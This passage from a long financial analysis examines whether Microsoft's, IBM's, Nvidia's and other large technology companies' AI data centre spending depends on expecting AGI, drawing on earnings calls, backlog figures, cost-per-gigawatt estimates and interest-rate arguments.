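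This argument has the same weakness as Nadella's. Radiologists kept their jobs because software could read a scan but could not do the rest of the job. An AI that could also talk to the patient, weigh the other evidence and decide on a diagnosis would leave them much less to do, and most definitions of AGI describe roughly that kind of system.

Huang expects Nvidia to need more software engineers, which would be strange if he thought that Astra could outperform people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI. When he says that AGI is here, he seems to mean that AI can now do a great many tasks very well. That is true, and most people who doubt that AGI has arrived would agree with it.

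## How Microsoft justifies its AI spending without counting on AGI

Nvidia gets paid when it delivers a chip, but Microsoft, which buys the chips, gets its money back only if customers spend years renting them or paying for software that runs on them. Satya Nadella's doubts about AGI are therefore harder to reconcile with Microsoft's business than Jensen Huang's confidence is with Nvidia's.

Nadella argues that the AI services Microsoft already sells can justify its spending, and that the company holds back on spending that only AGI would justify. The figures mostly support him, but his case is weakened by the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to build very powerful AI, buy a large share of those services.

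### $80 billion or $800 billion?

In February 2025, just after Nadella had named 10 percent growth as the real benchmark for AI, Patel asked whether Microsoft should be spending "like $800 billion" instead of $80 billion. If the world economy could grow that fast within a couple of years, he said, the bottleneck would be computing power. But if that kind of growth is not coming, $80 billion looks like a lot for a company whose AI revenue was then $13 billion a year.

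Nadella agreed, but he objected to building on the assumption that customers would come. He said supply and demand did not have to match at every moment, but Microsoft had to show that its past investment was meeting current demand before it invested again, "maybe exponentially even". He judged this by revenue from inference, which means running finished models for customers. When Patel replied that the railway builders of the Industrial Revolution had not waited for ticket sales, Nadella said "there was a lot of money lost".

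Nadella gave a fuller answer in November 2025, when Patel asked what a hyperscaler should do if the AI that Sam Altman expected in three years did not arrive until 2040. He said Microsoft should treat research compute, the capacity it uses to develop new models, as research and development. The company sets that budget in advance and might increase the capacity tenfold every 16 months or two years. The rest of its computing capacity should follow demand. Microsoft could build early, but only if its demand forecast was not "completely off kilter".

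Microsoft follows two more rules to limit its losses if the forecast is wrong. The first is to keep data centres usable for many kinds of work, including training models, generating data and serving customers, and for models from different developers. Nadella said a company that designed its network around one kind of model was "one tweak away" from having wasted the money. The second is to spread purchases over several generations of chips. Nvidia's newer chips need very different power and cooling, and Nadella did not want to spend four or five years writing off a huge purchase of a single generation.

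A company could follow all these rules without deciding when AGI will arrive. A bet on AGI would be easiest to miss in the research budget, because research spending does not have to match any customer's order. Suppose research starts with 10 percent of Microsoft's computing power, and the total grows sixfold every two years because the company doubles its electricity supply and new chips do three times as much work per watt. If research compute grows tenfold every two years, its share rises to 17 percent after two years and 28 percent after four. Microsoft would then need a good reason to think that better models will be profitable.

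On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the company allocated its scarce chips first to its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, then to research and development, with the remainder going to Azure customers. So Microsoft was giving its researchers chips it could have rented out. It evidently expected AI to keep improving, though better coding assistants alone would justify the research.

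### The sites Microsoft gave up

Nadella's caution had already affected what Microsoft built. According to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the second interviewer in November 2025, the company paused much of its expansion in the second half of 2024. It gave up data centre sites it had planned to lease and stopped work on others. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over some of the leases. SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft's data centres to be able to use 12 to 13 gigawatts of electricity by 2028, but cut its forecast to about 9.5.

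Dylan Patel told Nadella that he had created a competitor. Oracle's cloud business had been a fifth the size of Microsoft's, and Patel expected it to be bigger than Microsoft's by the end of 2027. Oracle was earning gross margins of 35 percent on work that Microsoft had turned down.

Nadella said Microsoft had not wanted to become a "hoster for one company". He thought OpenAI would be a large independent business, and that any company of that size would eventually run its own data centres. Serving one or two AI laboratories could also crowd out the thousands of smaller customers who buy storage and databases along with AI, and Nadella expected much of Microsoft's profit to come from those additional services. Location also mattered, because European rules prevented Microsoft from handling every request from Europe in Texas.

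Dylan Patel's best objection was that Microsoft could have built the extra 3.5 gigawatts of capacity and used it for Azure, Office and Copilot instead of for OpenAI. Nadella answered that he might want that capacity in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, and might want to spread it over 2027 and 2028 to get newer chips.

Those are sensible reasons, but Microsoft soon ran short of capacity. By the time of the interview it was renting from smaller cloud companies, including Nebius, Lambda and Iris Energy. On Microsoft's April 2026 call, Hood expected the shortage to last at least until the end of the year. The pause probably lost Microsoft some sales, but it is still good evidence that Nadella meant what he said, because he gave up business to avoid depending too heavily on one customer.

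Nadella's price forecast has been less accurate so far. In February 2025 he predicted an "overbuild" as companies and governments raced to add computing power. He was "thrilled" that Microsoft would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because he expected the overbuild to bring prices down. But prices rose in 2026. Hood said in April that higher component prices would add about $25 billion to that year's capital expenditure. In July she pointed to prices on the spot market, where companies rent chips at short notice, as a sign of shortage. Prices could still fall in time for the 2027 and 2028 leases.

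In October 2025, Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80 percent within a year and roughly double its data centre footprint within two years, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. It added a gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025 and another in the second quarter of 2026. At a gigawatt a quarter, Microsoft would take less than a year to build the 3.5 gigawatts that disappeared from SemiAnalysis's forecast.

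### What Microsoft spends and what it earns

Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June. The first four rows of this table cover its 2026 financial year, in which capital expenditure came to about $145 billion. Short-lived assets are mainly chips and servers, while long-lived ones include buildings and land.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Share on short-lived assets | Backlog at end of quarter |
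|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | About $391 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | About two-thirds | $625 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | About two-thirds | $627 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | About two-thirds | $678 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | About three-quarters | $677 billion |

The first quarter's spending figure comes from Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent research firm. That quarter's backlog is calculated from the 73 percent growth Microsoft reported a year later. The latest split between short-lived and long-lived assets comes from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. The other figures come from Microsoft's results and earnings calls.

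Microsoft's capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July, almost entirely because of a change in accounting. The company decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, so many future leases will count as operating leases, which capital expenditure excludes. Hood said on Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call that the investment plan was otherwise unchanged. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the forecast was about $170 billion by October. Hood said the latest quarter's spending reflected late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

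Microsoft's AI revenue has grown faster than Dwarkesh Patel assumed in February 2025. At the rate he assumed, it would have reached roughly $25 billion a year by early 2026. In the quarter to March 2026, it passed an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123 percent from a year earlier.

Microsoft can also still pay for its AI spending with cash from its own business. After capital expenditure, it had $19.6 billion of cash left over in the quarter to June 2026, and Hood expects it to stay in surplus through the financial year to June 2027.

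### What $100 of data centre spending must earn

Comparing one year's spending with one year's revenue is misleading, because a data centre earns money for several years. A rough calculation gives a fairer test. It rests on these assumptions:

- Of every $100, $75 buys chips and other equipment and $25 buys buildings and land.
- The buildings last 25 years, and Microsoft refills them when the equipment wears out.
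- Running costs such as electricity and staff take 30 cents of every dollar of revenue.
- The data centre earns the same amount each year, starting immediately.

Microsoft's accounts assume that servers last six years. At that rate, the equipment loses $12.50 of value a year and the buildings lose $1, or $13.50 in total. Covering both that loss and running costs takes about $19 of revenue a year. Investors also want a return, and at 10 percent a year the required revenue rises to about $29.

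| Equipment lasts | Yearly revenue to recover the cost | Yearly revenue for a 10 percent return |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $19 | $29 |
| 5 years | $23 | $32 |
| 4 years | $28 | $38 |

If the equipment lasts five or six years, the $80 billion that Patel asked about would therefore have to bring in about $23 billion to $26 billion a year. By early 2026, Microsoft's annual AI revenue had risen by $24 billion. The figures match partly by luck, because some of the $80 billion went to ordinary cloud services and later spending helped produce the new revenue. But the comparison explains why a company would spend $80 billion without expecting AGI.

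Microsoft's $145 billion of spending in the 2026 financial year needs to bring in between $41 billion and $47 billion a year. Its cloud revenue, which includes Azure and online Office subscriptions, rose 30 percent to $63.9 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That increase is equivalent to about $59 billion a year. Some of the growth would have happened without the new data centres, and some of the spending only replaced old equipment. Microsoft's cloud revenue seems to be growing enough to justify the spending, but each new year's spending will require further growth.

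By the same arithmetic, $800 billion would have to bring in $230 billion to $260 billion a year. Microsoft's entire cloud business brought in $214 billion in the 2026 financial year. The revenue would also have to arrive soon. If customers came two years late, equipment that lasts six years would have only four left, and the required revenue would rise to at least $38 a year for every $100 spent. So even someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2035 would have no reason to buy chips for it in 2025.

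Patel also argued that even "some chance" of such growth might justify a huge investment. If the chance was one in five and the data centres would otherwise earn nothing, revenue in the good case would have to be five times as high, or at least $1.15 trillion a year. That is not absurd if the world economy is growing by an extra $10 trillion a year. But four times out of five, Microsoft would lose more than five years of operating profit, which was $155 billion in the 2026 financial year. A company can reasonably refuse a bet that is good on average if losing would ruin it.

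### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the 2026 financial year, including revenue-sharing payments, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that this revenue was $10 billion in the next quarter alone, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

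OpenAI appears to account for a much larger share of Microsoft's AI revenue than of its cloud revenue. Hood told analysts in July that nearly 90 percent of cloud revenue came from customers other than the companies developing leading AI models. But Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis that tied about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Both figures can be true because most cloud revenue comes from older products such as email, databases and storage. The 70 percent figure is more relevant to whether AI spending depends on these companies. It is plausible because OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 65 percent of the $37 billion annual rate that Microsoft's AI business had reached by March, although the two figures cover different periods.

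The laboratories also account for a large part of the backlog. In January 2026 Microsoft said that about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $281 billion, came from OpenAI. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which presumably makes up most of that amount. Hood said that a large Azure commitment from OpenAI had helped drive the jump in new orders that quarter, so the backlog already includes it.

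Microsoft did not give OpenAI's share of the backlog in July, but it said that the whole backlog had grown by 84 percent in a year and the part without OpenAI by 25 percent. The first figure implies a backlog of about $368 billion in June 2025. Even if none of that came from OpenAI, growth of 25 percent would have brought the part without OpenAI to only $461 billion, leaving at least $217 billion, or 32 percent, for OpenAI. If OpenAI still had $281 billion outstanding, as it did in December, its share would be 41 percent.

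Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. If the backlog already includes all of that money, it adds about 7 percentage points to the share owed by AI laboratories. The two laboratories together would make up between two-fifths and half of everything business customers have promised to pay Microsoft.

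Nadella explained the pause in November 2025 by telling his interviewers that having "a massive book of business with one customer" was not a business. Two months later, Microsoft disclosed that one customer accounted for 45 percent of its backlog. The pause kept that share from being even larger, but it did not make Microsoft's customer base as varied as Nadella said he wanted.

### Does Microsoft hold the AGI bet indirectly?

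A critic could accept all of Nadella's rules and still argue that Microsoft is indirectly betting on AGI, whether or not Nadella believes in it. Investors fund OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they hope for something like AGI. The two labs spend much of that money on computing, and Microsoft counts their orders as demand and buys chips to meet it. If the investors lost that hope, a good part of this demand would disappear.

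Nadella's comments give this objection some support. In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether he believed the laboratories' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028, with revenue doubling or tripling every year. Nadella said an independent laboratory has to "put some numbers out there" to raise the money for its computing bills, and then said Microsoft had "a massive book of business with these chaps". He credited the laboratories with real progress, but he was also saying that the need to raise money had shaped the forecasts of companies that owed Microsoft a great deal.

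But not all of those forecasts require AGI. An AI lab could probably earn $100 billion a year from chatbots and programming tools, since Microsoft earns more than three times that from software and cloud services that are much less capable than AGI. If the lab's revenue then doubled every year for five years, it would reach $3.2 trillion, or about 5 percent of the world's wages by Patel's estimate. Revenue that high would require AI to do a large share of people's work.

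OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft seem closer to the first case. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would spend the $217 billion to $281 billion it has promised in five to seven years. It would not have to spend much more each year than it does now, but it would have to sustain that spending while also paying Oracle, Amazon and its other suppliers. It might manage that with a large, profitable business that falls well short of AGI, but the critic is right if OpenAI is relying on new investors to pay its bills.

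Hood said in January that customers had already contracted for many of Microsoft's new chips for most or all of their useful life. These contracts protect Microsoft if a customer finds a cheaper supplier, but not if the customer runs out of money. Microsoft also owns shares in both laboratories, so if one collapsed, Microsoft would lose both revenue and the value of its shares.

Microsoft's second reply is that it could slow its spending. An analyst asked in July how the company would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood answered that chips and servers were now the largest part of capital expenditure and that Microsoft could order them at fairly short notice, so it could buy fewer. It could also delay fitting out buildings. Nadella added that everyone at the company was reading about 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic. But slowing down would not help with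 equipment Microsoft already has. Based on the shares in the table above, it spent about $125 billion on short-lived assets in the 15 months to September 2026.

The third reply is that other customers could use the same capacity. This is convincing while demand exceeds supply. If OpenAI had given up some of its chips in July 2026, Microsoft could probably have rented them out again within weeks. But a large laboratory is most likely to fail when investors are abandoning AI companies in general. In that case, flexible data centres would protect Microsoft much less, because other laboratories would also be giving up chips and rental prices would fall just as Microsoft needed new customers.

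Microsoft's best evidence is the growth of its business with customers other than the leading AI laboratories. These customers accounted for all the increase in the backlog between March and June 2026. Paid subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, rose from 15 million in January to more than 30 million in July. England's National Health Service is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved users an average of 43 minutes a day. These customers are paying for help with their current work, and few would cancel just because AGI became less likely.

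Much of the comfortable margin between Microsoft's cloud growth and what its spending has to earn seems to come from OpenAI. Revenue from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter in the 2026 financial year and then reached $10 billion. A year earlier it was presumably below that average, so it had probably grown by at least $4 billion a quarter, or $16 billion a year. If all of that counts as cloud revenue, the rest of Microsoft's cloud business grew by at most $43 billion a year, which is near the bottom of the range that the $145 billion of spending has to earn. This comparison overstates the risk, because Microsoft would have needed fewer chips without OpenAI.

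Microsoft therefore has an indirect stake in the bet on AGI. If that bet fails, the company could survive because around nine-tenths of its revenue comes from elsewhere, but its recent AI spending might earn a poor return.

### The figures that would decide it

The most useful figure would be the share of their computing bills that the laboratories pay from their own sales. A laboratory that spends $40 billion a year on computing and earns $50 billion from people who use its models is an ordinary, if very large, customer of Microsoft's. If it earns only $15 billion, investors are paying most of the bill, and Microsoft's sales depend on those investors staying confident. Anthropic has published a prospectus for its share sale and OpenAI has filed one confidentially, so outsiders should be able to estimate this figure much better than they could a year ago.

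Microsoft does not publish how much of its AI capacity goes to the laboratories or to its own research, or how much profit it makes on OpenAI's business. It does disclose how much OpenAI owes it, which was $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, or about three months of revenue at that year's average rate. If that debt started to grow much faster than OpenAI's purchases, it would be an early sign that OpenAI was having trouble paying.

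The rental price of older chips would show whether Microsoft could find new customers for them. The calculation for $100 of spending assumes that equipment earns as much in its last year as in its first. If newer chips did the same work more cheaply, and an older chip could therefore earn only half as much after three years, Microsoft would need far more revenue at the start. It would also find it very hard to replace a contract with OpenAI that lasted the chip's whole life.

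## Arvind Krishna's calculation, and whether the industry's spending assumes AGI

Satya Nadella doubts claims of AGI but argues that Microsoft's spending makes sense without it. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, doubts the spending too. In December 2025 he gave today's AI technology almost no chance of leading to AGI, and said there was "no way" companies would earn a return on all the data centres they had announced.

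Krishna probably overstated the cost, and AI's results in 2026 make his estimate of the odds of AGI look much too low. But he was right that the announced data centres need far more revenue than AI brings in today. Ordinary business could supply a good part of that revenue. The most aggressive plans are easier to understand if the people making them think something like AGI is at least possible.

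### The $8 trillion estimate

Krishna made his estimate on The Verge's podcast Decoder, after the host suggested that the spending might not be worth it without AGI. The transcript, The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, gives his reasoning:

1. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion.
2. Companies seem to have announced about 100 gigawatts "in chasing AGI", which comes to $8 trillion.
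3. They would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest. This implies a rate of 10 percent.
4. They have to get their use out of the equipment within five years, because they will then have to throw it away and refill the building.

For comparison, Fortune (2025) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that all the world's data centres were using about 55 gigawatts.

Krishna's multiplication is right, but most other estimates of the cost per gigawatt are lower. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects data centres with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt (Wccftech's *Foxconn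 Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Krishna may have been including power plants, which he mentioned earlier in the interview, but that would not explain his later statement on another podcast that the chips alone cost $60 billion to $80 billion (IBTimes UK's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Says AI Is Not A Bubble*).

Ten percent is also a high interest rate. Alphabet and Microsoft can borrow at much lower rates, although their shareholders may well expect that kind of return.

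Krishna contradicted himself about how much wears out. Earlier in the interview, he said that after five years "you throw away a little piece", because the concrete, steel, power supply and networking can still be used. He seemed to estimate that about half remains useful.

These assumptions greatly affect how much the data centers would have to earn. The last column below shows what 100 gigawatts would have to earn each year, after running costs such as electricity, to recover the investment and pay investors a 10 percent return. It assumes that the long-lived parts last 25 years.

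| Assumptions | Total cost | 10 percent of the cost | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion per gigawatt, all replaced after five years | $8 trillion | $800 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| The same, but half of it lasts 25 years | $8 trillion | $800 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $44 billion per gigawatt, only the hardware replaced after five years | $4.4 trillion | $440 billion | $950 billion |
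| The same, but companies build only 50 gigawatts | $2.2 trillion | $220 billion | $470 billion |

In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff and the cost of capital. A hundred would cost $850 billion a year, or $1.3 trillion if the hardware lasted only three years and $700 billion if it lasted seven.

The industry is a long way from earning that much. Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of AI, had reached annualized AI revenue of only $37 billion by early 2026. But companies will take years to build 100 gigawatts of capacity, if they ever do.

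Krishna himself gave a reason to think AI suppliers could earn $950 billion a year. He said AI would unlock "trillions of dollars of productivity" for businesses. In describing IBM's plans for quantum computing, he cited consultants' estimates that technology suppliers might capture 20 to 30 percent of the value they created. If AI suppliers captured the same share, they could earn $950 billion a year once AI was worth $3.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion a year to its users. By his own figures, a return would be hard to earn but possible without AGI.

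Another of Krishna's forecasts supports his case better, though he didn't use it that way. He expects better chips and new designs to make computing up to 100 times cheaper in about five years. If the improvement is only tenfold, and the rent on older chips falls just as fast, a chip would have to earn back about half its price in its first year to give investors a 10 percent return, compared with about a quarter if its rent stayed the same. That would be very difficult. So far, though, rents have risen instead. Krishna said in June 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had doubled in six months.

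Krishna does not think AI is a bubble. If ten companies compete, he expects two or three to make a lot of money and some lenders to take losses. Others can then buy the failed companies' assets for perhaps 30 cents on the dollar and run them at a profit, as happened with fibre-optic cables after the dot-com crash.

### A 0 to 1 percent chance of AGI

In the same interview, Krishna put the chance that "the current set of known technologies" would lead to AGI at 0 to 1 percent. He argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are statistical, and that AGI would require combining them with the hard knowledge people have built up over thousands of years. He said only "maybe" about whether that combination would achieve AGI.

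Krishna did not define AGI or give a date, so nothing that happened in 2026 can strictly refute him. But someone who gives an outcome a 1 percent chance should be surprised by rapid progress towards it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, and AI has helped to solve famous problems in mathematics. No evidence could change an estimate of zero, but if results like these are ten times as likely when LLMs are on a path to AGI as when they are not, anyone who started at 1 percent should now be at about 9 percent.

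Agents may also have gained some of what Krishna thought was missing. He asked where the "deterministic piece" was, meaning a part that follows fixed rules. An LLM can now run code, or write a mathematical proof that a deterministic program checks step by step. If Krishna counts such combinations as a new technology, he could be right about LLMs alone and still see AGI arrive soon. But his doubts do fit some remaining weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loses what it has learned when a session ends.

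He could also be right that the spending won't pay off even if he is wrong about AGI. If several companies built AGI at about the same time, competition might push its price down to its running cost, and customers would get most of the benefit.

### IBM's interest and Krishna's later statements

In *IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, Prickett Morgan (2025) wrote that Krishna might seem to have "a bad case of sour grapes" because Nvidia, not IBM, dominates AI hardware. He also said Krishna might just know business customers better than the enthusiasts do.

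Krishna's view also suits IBM's business. In June 2026 he told the podcast Masters of Scale that IBM was neither a hyperscaler nor a provider of leading AI models, and that its role was to help clients use AI economically. He compared giving every task to the largest models to driving children to school in an 18-wheel truck. He also predicted that leading models would become commodities within one to three years, letting customers switch easily between them. IBM would benefit from these changes because it sells smaller models and software for managing other companies' models. By July the AI boom was also hurting IBM's sales, as clients diverted money to AI hardware.

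Krishna still doubted the economics of the data centres. A summary published with the transcript of the podcast, *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* (2026), gives his new totals as 125 gigawatts and $8 trillion to $12 trillion. He now expected the price of AI to go "way up", because suppliers had to justify their investment. If prices rise first and fall later, this is compatible with his forecast of much cheaper computing over five years. But higher prices would help data centre owners earn the return he had called impossible, if customers kept buying.

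Krishna does not doubt that AI is useful. Millward (2026) reports in *IBM CEO Krishna* that he expects it to raise productivity by 30 to 40 percent, and that IBM's AI business was bringing in more than $4 billion a year. In *IBM CEO*, a November 2026 article for Fortune, Krishna (2026) told companies that rationing AI was "a slow way to lose". He gave an example from IBM's quantum computing research, in which a freely available model made a hardware design 52 times faster for $26, while a leading commercial model made it 204 times faster for $299. He recommended the cheap model for early candidates and the expensive one for the final chip.

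The article also weakens his claim that companies were building data centres to chase AGI. He wrote that 2026 would be the first year the world spent more on running AI than on training it. Much of the computing therefore serves people who already use AI.

### What the largest companies are spending

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that had not yet started made up $1.3 trillion, and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

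Bloomberg's total is less than half of Krishna's $8 trillion, but it covers only what five companies had committed to, while Krishna was counting what the whole industry had announced. Bloomberg's total also mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, and some of the money is not for data centres.

Capital expenditure in 2026 alone could reach $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

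| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Oracle | Up to about $88 billion |

Oracle's figure is the total minus the other four companies' figures. Those four spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to the business news site Quartz.

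The calculation used for Microsoft implies that every $100 spent on data centres has to bring in about $29 to $32 a year. The five companies would therefore need an extra $240 billion to $265 billion in yearly revenue to justify their 2026 spending, plus further revenue to justify whatever they spend in 2027.

They are also running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta now spend more than they take in, and Oracle expects to do so until 2028. If these companies have to borrow more, their plans will depend more on lenders sharing their confidence.

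### Nvidia's investments in its own customers

In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised at the same time to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing that would run on Nvidia chips.

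Critics call these deals circular because some of Nvidia's money comes back to it as sales. Under the original plan, OpenAI would have received about $10 billion from Nvidia for each gigawatt. If the hardware for a gigawatt costs $30 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia would have financed about a third of the purchase, and most of the spending would have gone to Nvidia. Nvidia would still have reported those sales as revenue, and investors might have taken them as proof of demand. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers similarly lent money to their customers, and lost a lot of it when the customers failed.

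However, Nvidia receives shares in return, and these could be worth more than it paid. The deals are also small compared with its sales, which are about $463 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate; $30 billion is around 6 percent of that. More than half of its data centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, which can pay with money from their own large businesses.

The main danger for Nvidia is that it would lose an investment and a customer at once if OpenAI ran out of money. OpenAI's orders are also weaker evidence that AI is profitable than orders from a bank or a hospital, because OpenAI relies partly on its suppliers to fund them.

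### How executives can doubt AGI and still spend

There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true of the same company.

AI may pay off simply as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that many industries can use in many ways. If so, customers should keep renewing at prices that cover the full cost of the data centres, and companies should order fewer chips when sales slow. Microsoft fits this quite well, because it tries to match its spending to demand and has given up sites to avoid relying on one customer. IBM's experience as a user also fits. Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM spent more on AI than it saved for the first six months to a year, but that after the second year its return was ten times its spending. He also thinks about 80 percent of companies either get no return from AI or don't know what to do with it. These companies could become customers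 later, but they are not yet paying for the data centres.

Companies may also think building too little is riskier than building too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, because Alphabet could find other uses for extra capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too little was the greater risk.

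A simple calculation shows how this can justify building for demand that will probably never come. Suppose a company can sell unneeded capacity for 30 cents on the dollar, Krishna's figure, so it loses 70 cents. If it lacks capacity that it does need, it loses $2.80 of future profit for every dollar it failed to invest. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the capacity is above 20 percent:

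0.70 / (0.70 + 2.80) = 0.20

An executive could think that AGI-sized demand was unlikely and still build for it. If this reasoning drives the spending, companies whose existing businesses AI threatens should build the most, even when they are short of cash. Alphabet and Meta broadly fit this pattern, since AI could change how people search and where they see advertisements. But no company publishes its own version of the $2.80 figure, and a high enough guess would justify almost any budget. If every company reasons this way, together they can build far too much.

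A less flattering explanation is that executives tell different audiences different things. The best evidence would be private documents that contradicted their public statements. The emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are mostly evidence against this explanation, because Microsoft's executives had doubts about AGI in private too. Jensen Huang is a better example, since he told analysts that AGI milestones were senseless and celebrated one on social media 11 days later. Krishna tells investors to be wary of data centres and business leaders to use more AI, but the two messages are consistent because a technology can benefit its users and still disappoint its investors.

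Finally, some executives may expect AGI under another name. Nadella has a "superintelligence team", and Zuckerberg says that Meta is pursuing superintelligence. He argued against building too little because Meta would be out of position if superintelligence arrived in three years and the company had planned for five. Quartz also quotes him as planning "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time". At the price Epoch AI gives, each 100 gigawatts would cost $4.4 trillion. Research budgets that grew faster than sales year after year would also support this explanation, as would business plans that made a profit only if AI replaced a large share of the workforce.

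Ordinary demand explains most of Microsoft's spending, although some of that demand comes from laboratories that are trying to build AGI. The fear of building too little seems more important at Alphabet. Meta's spending is easier to explain because Zuckerberg doesn't share Nadella's doubts. The other two main sceptics lead Nvidia, which gets most of its revenue from the companies that build data centres, and IBM, which is not trying to keep up with those companies. Part of the apparent contradiction comes from attributing the doubts about AGI and the industry's entire $828 billion of spending to the same people.

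### What interest rates imply about AGI

Financial markets offer a check on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they later developed into an academic paper, that if people expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates would be high. Somebody who expects to be much richer has less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer lenders more. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone also has little reason to save. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

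real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If θ is 1, impatience is 1 percent and there is no risk of extinction, then 2 percent growth produces a real interest rate of 3 percent. With Nadella's 10 percent growth, the rate would be 11 percent.

When Chow and colleagues wrote the post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

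Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certainty of AGI than against a moderate chance of it. A bond's price reflects an average over possible futures, and those in which people stay poorer count most because people would need the money most then. Suppose growth over the next 30 years has a 20 percent chance of being 10 percent a year and will otherwise be 2 percent. In the formula above, that chance of faster growth raises the 30-year real rate from 3 percent to only about 3.7 percent. Even odds would raise it to 5 percent. Fairly low rates are therefore compatible with the 20 percent chance that justified extra building in the earlier example, so executives who build for AGI-sized demand need not be more optimistic than bond investors.

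Critics have also questioned whether high growth would raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it can mean more of the same goods, or better goods and new ones. If AI produced a treatment that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, they might save more now to afford it, which would push rates down. The argument that expecting extinction would raise rates also has a weakness, because people who think humanity may survive have a reason to keep their savings, and few would run up large debts on the assumption that nobody would be alive to collect them.

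*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a second reason for interest rates to rise. If wealth determines future control of AI labour, people will compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In the paper's model, this competition raises rates without changing anyone's relative share, because everyone does the same.

The rise in real interest rates since 2021 is hard to interpret as a forecast of AGI, because companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up even if nobody expects it.

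### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors grew much more nervous in the autumn. At the end of October, worries about the $828 billion of spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, by $1 trillion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. On 5 November the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed the fall to concerns about financing and returns, and to the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

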